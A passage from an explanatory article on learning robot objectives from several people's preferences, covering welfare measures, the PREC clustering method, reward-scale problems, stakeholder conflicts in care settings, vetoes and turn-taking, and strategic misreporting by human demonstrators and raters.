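| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
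| C, if worth only 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Route A has the best average but leaves 40% of users with nothing. Route C has the best minimum, and Route E has the best Nash welfare. If the robot could serve each group separately, everyone would get 1, and that option would be best on all three measures.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which three options all have an average value of ½. Half the people value them at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half at 0, ½ and 1. A robot that maximises the average has no reason to choose the middle option, even if it knows both rewards perfectly, whereas Nash and worst-off welfare both rank that option highest. Zhong and colleagues therefore keep each party's answers separate until the designers have chosen a welfare measure.

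### PREC and its scripted users

The most direct test of one policy against a few or many comes from Kim and colleagues. Their method, PREC (preference-based reward clustering), uses labels of "good" or "bad" for single clips. Each group has its own small reward network on top of the shared movement-prediction network, which Kim and colleagues call the encoder. If R̄ₖ(ξ) is the average reward per step that group k's network gives to clip ξ, the probability of a "good" label is:

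P(good | ξ, group k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R̄ₖ(ξ)))

PREC groups users with a variant of EM that assigns each user entirely to the most probable group before refitting the rewards. A user's labels count fully toward their own group's reward and with a weight of 0.05 toward every other group's. Kim and colleagues call this a leak. They prove that no round lowers the quantity the method maximises if the groups' prior shares are fixed.

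The leak keeps a very small group's reward from fitting its members' labels too closely. With 30 users who give equal numbers of labels, a group of ten gets about 9% of its training weight from outsiders. A group of two gets about 41% from them, because the 28 outsiders have a combined weight of 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 and the two members have a combined weight of 2. This makes a small group's reward more stable, but it also pulls that reward toward what everyone else wants.

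Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots, using 30 scripted users and no human raters. Each user scored a clip by its own mix of three measures, such as steady posture, straight movement and keeping to a target speed, and rated the clip good if the score was above 0.5.

The first test measured how well the method grouped users who had each given 50 labels. The table shows silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1. They are high when users' true weights are much closer to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other group:

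| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Estimate each user's weights on the true measures, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Train a separate model for each user, then cluster | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

The second method had an advantage because the researchers gave it the three measures that users cared about, but it still did much worse than PREC with five groups. It estimates each user's weights from only 50 labels before grouping anyone, whereas PREC improves the groups and the rewards together. With two groups, the methods performed similarly, and PREC did slightly worse on one of the four robots.

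The researchers then trained a policy for each group and scored its behaviour by each user's mixture. Users gave 50 labels for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. With three or five groups, PREC ranked at or near the top for all four robots on average welfare, the welfare of the worst-off user and Nash welfare. It did better than a single pooled policy, a separate policy for each user, and a version of variational preference learning that the researchers had adapted to these labels. The pattern largely held when they added noise that altered 16% or 28% of the labels, including random mistakes, skipped clips and too much attention to the end of a clip.

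Their worst-off measure is the average score of the lowest-scoring 30% of users, which here means nine people. If eight of them get 0.7 and one gets 0, the average is still 0.62. A policy can therefore fail one or two people badly without lowering the average much.

For the two-legged walking robot, removing the leak lowered worst-off welfare from 0.48 to 0.36, removing the shared encoder lowered it to 0.43, and removing both lowered it to 0.19. But the leak doesn't always help by itself. For the hopping robot without the shared encoder, average welfare was 0.64 with the leak and 0.68 without it.

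In an appendix experiment on the hopping robot, the researchers varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC was generally well ahead of both the pooled policy and the individual ones. Individual policies improved steadily with more labels, and at 500 they overtook PREC on average and Nash welfare. When labels were scarce, the pooled policy had the best or nearly the best welfare for the worst-off user, so one policy for everyone may be the safest choice with very little data, even for the people it suits least. Worst-off welfare under the pooled policy fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels.

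The number 500 is unlikely to carry over to real users. The scripted users all used the same three measures and the same threshold for "good". Human raters might care about something else, which would favour individual models, or label less consistently, which would favour groups.

### The cost of validating policies

Kim and colleagues argue for using a small number of policies even when each user provides plenty of data. In their example of medical leg exoskeletons, which are Class II prescription devices in the US, every extra policy adds to the validation work.

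To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than one in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Five group policies would need about 15,000 trials, and 1,000 personal policies would need about 3 million. Whenever a user's policy changed, testers would have to repeat its trials.

Learning the rewards can be quick. Kalra and colleagues trained their anonymous preference model for a simulated humanoid in about 14 seconds, compared with five hours for variational preference learning. Each new user could then get a personal reward by answering some questions. But the robot still had to learn a separate policy for each reward, and a regulator would want to see those policies tested.

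The argument is weaker for robots with a few adjustable settings. If an exoskeleton's push timing can vary only within a range the maker has tested, a new user's preferred timing does not need its own clinical trial. The maker has to test combinations of settings across the whole range, which is practical for two settings and much harder for twenty. A neural network trained separately for each user has no such range to test.

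### Why rewards from different people do not add up

Kim and colleagues could average their scripted users' rewards because they defined every reward on the same scale from 0 to 1, but rewards inferred from real people have no common scale.

If all of Group 2's values in the original cup example are multiplied by five, Route B is still worth more to them than C, and C more than A, so a consistent member of Group 2 makes the same choices as before. But the average values become 0.6 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.82 for C, so the route with the highest average changes from C to B. We can't tell from the data which set of values is right. People's mistakes don't let us work out the scale either, because we can't separate it from β using their choices.

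Worst-off welfare has the same weakness. In the version where C is worth 0.3, multiplying Group 2's values by five raises the minimum for route E from 0.2 to 0.8, so E replaces C as the best route. This change doesn't affect the ranking by Nash welfare, because it multiplies every route's score by 1.9. But adding 1 to all of Group 2's values, which also changes none of their choices, makes A the best route by Nash welfare instead of E. This happens because Nash welfare depends on where zero is set, and comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

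*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) discusses several remedies. The simplest is to rescale each person's rewards so that the worst possible policy for that person scores 0 and the best scores 1. This gives everyone the same range, including people who hardly care what the robot does. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) reports that economists often criticize such choices of scale as arbitrary.

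The result also depends on which options the designers include. Suppose they add a route on which the robot bumps into the person's chair, worth 0 to Group 1 and −4 to Group 2. Group 1's scale stays the same, but Group 2's values for A, B and C become 0.8, 1 and 0.94, because all three are far better than a collision. Route A now has the best average, 0.92, compared with 0.80 for C. The robot therefore switches from the compromise to the route that Group 2 likes least of the original three, even though nobody would choose the added route.

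Another remedy is to rescale the weights instead of the rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's weights so that their squares add up to 1, then averages the weights across stakeholders. It also mentions the alternative of making the weights themselves add up to 1. Someone who cares only about speed has weights of (1, 0) under both rules, but someone who cares equally about speed and distance has weights of (0.71, 0.71) under the first and (0.5, 0.5) under the second, so the first gives their wishes 41% more influence.

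Alamdari and colleagues prefer methods that use only the order in which each person ranks the policies. A robot has infinitely many policies if it can choose actions at random, so they measure what share of all possible policies a person likes less than a given one. They represent each policy by how often it leads to each state and action, so the set of policies forms a shape whose volume they can measure. A policy is at a person's 80% mark if that person prefers it to the policies in 80% of the volume. They recommend choosing the policy whose lowest mark across all the people is as high as possible, and they prove that some policy always reaches a mark of at least about 37% for everyone.

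They tested this in a simulation in which one inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five simulated people each cared about a different warehouse, and the size of their penalties varied at random. The Gini index in the table is 0 when everyone does equally well:

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 |
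| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Highest lowest mark | 0.02 | 0.54 |

The sum rule achieved its high total by almost ignoring one person. In another version, where ten people cared about overlapping sets of warehouses, the gap was smaller, with Gini indices of 0.20 for the sum rule and 0.06 for the recommended rule.

The researchers rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 before calculating these scores, so differences in penalties didn't count. If one person really had ten times as much to lose, favouring that person might be fair. Beating a large share of policies also may not mean much, because most possible policies for a robot arm are useless. A policy could beat 99% of them for everyone and still annoy half the users. The method also requires a finite list of states and actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say it needs better algorithms to handle more than thousands of either.

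None of these remedies can determine from choices alone how much one person's loss matters compared with another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises older results in economics showing that which welfare rules are available depends on which comparisons between people one is willing to make. In John Harsanyi's defence of adding up rewards, those comparisons enter through the weight on each person. Somebody has to set those weights for a robot and be able to defend them.

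### A patient, a carer and a bystander

Learning a separate objective for each user can't resolve conflicts between people the robot affects at the same time. In a hospital corridor, a patient may want to walk back to their room alone, a carer may want the robot to go with the patient, and a visitor may want the robot out of the way.

The visitor is in the weakest position because bystanders usually give no demonstrations or ratings, so a learned objective includes their wishes only if the users care about them. In the cup example, the robot may pass someone other than the person who ordered the coffee. Zhong and colleagues leave the choice of who counts, and how much weight each person gets, outside their algorithm.

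Research on care robots has found such conflicts mostly by talking to people. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives and care staff all agreed that residents' autonomy should take priority over care. For instance, the robot could encourage a resident to go to therapy, but the resident would decide. But one caregiver said that some residents should not return to their rooms alone, depending on the situation, because staff could not find them afterwards.

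Caregivers in *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study of robots in assisted living, discussed who should supervise and control the robot. One said it was hard to do what is safest while trying to "preserve people's dignity and their ability to make choices". According to the paper, this balance is unclear even in care without robots.

*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020), a review, describes a study in which caregivers wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and get people to do things for their own good, such as taking their medication. In another study it covers, people felt that a robot should never have the authority to judge patients. A robot that makes a patient follow the carer's plan is hardly neutral, because it takes the carer's side. The first study's support for such a robot came from caregivers, not from the patients it would overrule.

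Technical work on these conflicts often gives one person priority. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, covers the case where a second person gives the robot a command while it is working for its user. A language model uses five of the user's earlier decisions in similar situations to pick the response the user would probably prefer. This may be reasonable when a guest interrupts the owner's robot, but it doesn't consider what the second person wants. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) instead has the robot weigh arguments for and against each action, and these arguments can change with the situation. People can inspect the reasons behind a decision, but someone still has to decide how strong each argument is.

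### Limits, vetoes and turns

A **shared safety limit** protects people without comparing their rewards. The designers rule out every option that breaks the limit, then choose among the rest. If every route must score at least 0.2 for distance, the cup robot can't take A but can still take E. The designers have to choose the limit carefully, because in the version where C scores only 0.3 on both speed and distance, a limit of 0.5 would leave only route B, which is worth nothing to Group 1. Methods that infer prohibitions from demonstrations, such as Shah and colleagues' MOCI, can't find a limit that only a bystander cares about.

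A **veto** lets people rule out options for themselves. In the version that Alamdari and colleagues adapt, a group making up a certain share of the people can block roughly the same share of the options. Suppose the robot has routes A, B and C, and one member of each of two groups sits at the table. Each person can block one route. The first blocks B, the second blocks A, and the robot takes C. This works even if C is worth only 0.3, and it doesn't require a common scale.

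A veto doesn't reflect how strongly a person objects, so mild annoyance counts as much as fear of injury. The result also depends on which options are listed, because people can waste their vetoes on bad ones. For a robot with infinitely many policies, Alamdari and colleagues have each person in turn remove an equal share of the policies, starting with those they like least. The robot then chooses the remaining policy with the highest total reward. This last step still compares rewards across people, but only among policies that nobody removed.

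**Taking turns** can beat a poor compromise. If the cup robot alternates between A and B, members of both groups average 0.5 per trip, which is better than C if C scores 0.3 and worse if it scores 0.7. Alternating makes sense only if a good trip tomorrow makes up for a bad one today. That may be true of coffee, but not of a confused patient who gets lost on the one day when the robot follows the patient's wishes instead of the carer's.

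### Teachers who exaggerate

People who share a robot also have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this by extending the **assistance game**, a model in which a robot acts for a person whose reward it does not know. With one person, both do better if the robot learns the true reward. In a multi-principal game, the robot acts for several people and tries to maximise, for example, the sum of their rewards, while each person tries to maximise their own.

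Standard IRL is easy to exploit in this situation. Maximum-entropy IRL finds a reward under which the robot's expected features match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose two people teach the cup robot how far to stay from a table. The first wants 20 cm and shows 20 cm. The second wants 60 cm. An honest demonstration would give an average of 40 cm, but if the second person shows 100 cm, the average is exactly 60. In general, a demonstrator who knows what the others have shown can aim for:

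feature to show = N × (feature wanted) − (sum of the others' features)

The first person could respond by showing 0 cm, but the second could then show 120 cm and get 60 cm again, so the person with more room to exaggerate gets the result they want.

The researchers wrote a program that searches for the best misleading demonstration and tested it on a small grid with two people. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two people's wishes overlapped, but did better with a misleading path when they conflicted. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that if demonstrations have little effect on the people who give them, every deterministic method sometimes rewards strategic behaviour, unless it allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide.

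A follow-up with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), uses the fact that demonstrations can have real consequences. If the second person has to wait for coffee that arrives by an absurdly wide route, exaggerating has a price. Each person then maximises:

c × (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from the robot's later behaviour)

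The number c is how much the demonstration matters to demonstrators compared with what the robot does later. A member of Group 1 who demonstrates C instead of A loses 0.3c and can gain at most 1 from the robot's later behaviour, so lying can't benefit them if c is above about 3.3. But people usually teach a robot so that it will do a task many times, and one slow cup of coffee during the lesson matters very little compared with a hundred later trips.

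Smaller consequences still reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote among three options, a tie leads to a random choice, and each person's values add up to 1. If one of the others votes for your second choice and the other for your third, an honest vote causes a three-way tie, which is worth ⅓ to you. Voting for your second choice makes it win, so you gain by lying whenever that choice is worth more than ⅓. This is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If people vote by demonstrating, and the demonstration matters as much as the result, you gain by lying only when twice the value of your second choice exceeds the value of your first plus ⅓, which is true for a ninth of the sets.

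Another drawback of honest demonstrations is that people show only their favourites. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, but neither would demonstrate it. Route C has the same problem in the cup example.

Fickinger and colleagues therefore let people take turns controlling the robot. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before, which gives them a reason to move on to their second choice. An option earns one point for each person who chooses it first, half a point for each who chooses it second and a third of a point for each who chooses it third. The robot then picks an option at random, half the time with equal chances and half the time with chances proportional to the points. With one member of each cup group, A and B get 1.33 points each and C gets 1, so C is the least likely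 choice. As with pooled comparisons, the order of people's choices doesn't show that C is worth 0.7 to both.

Raters can mislead a robot too, usually without penalty. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody. But with k raters, any method that never rewards lying can achieve as little as 1/k of the best average welfare, or half with two raters.

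They propose fitting each rater's weights separately and using the median of each weight. Suppose three people's weights on distance are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. If the third claims 1.0, the average rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but the median stays at 0.3. With enough answers from each rater, raters gain little by lying. However, this guarantee requires that the robot can set every feature independently. The cup robot can't, because no route is both the fastest and the most distant. The median also ignores how strongly the third person feels, even when they are telling the truth.

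These results come from theory and small simulations, so they don't show how often people would try to mislead a household robot. Alamdari and colleagues think that manipulation through IRL would be difficult, because someone would have to work out which behaviour leads to which inferred reward. Fickinger and colleagues' program did this quickly on a small grid. Someone at home wouldn't need a program to steer the arm in a wider arc than they want, and the recording would look the same as one from someone who does want that much distance.
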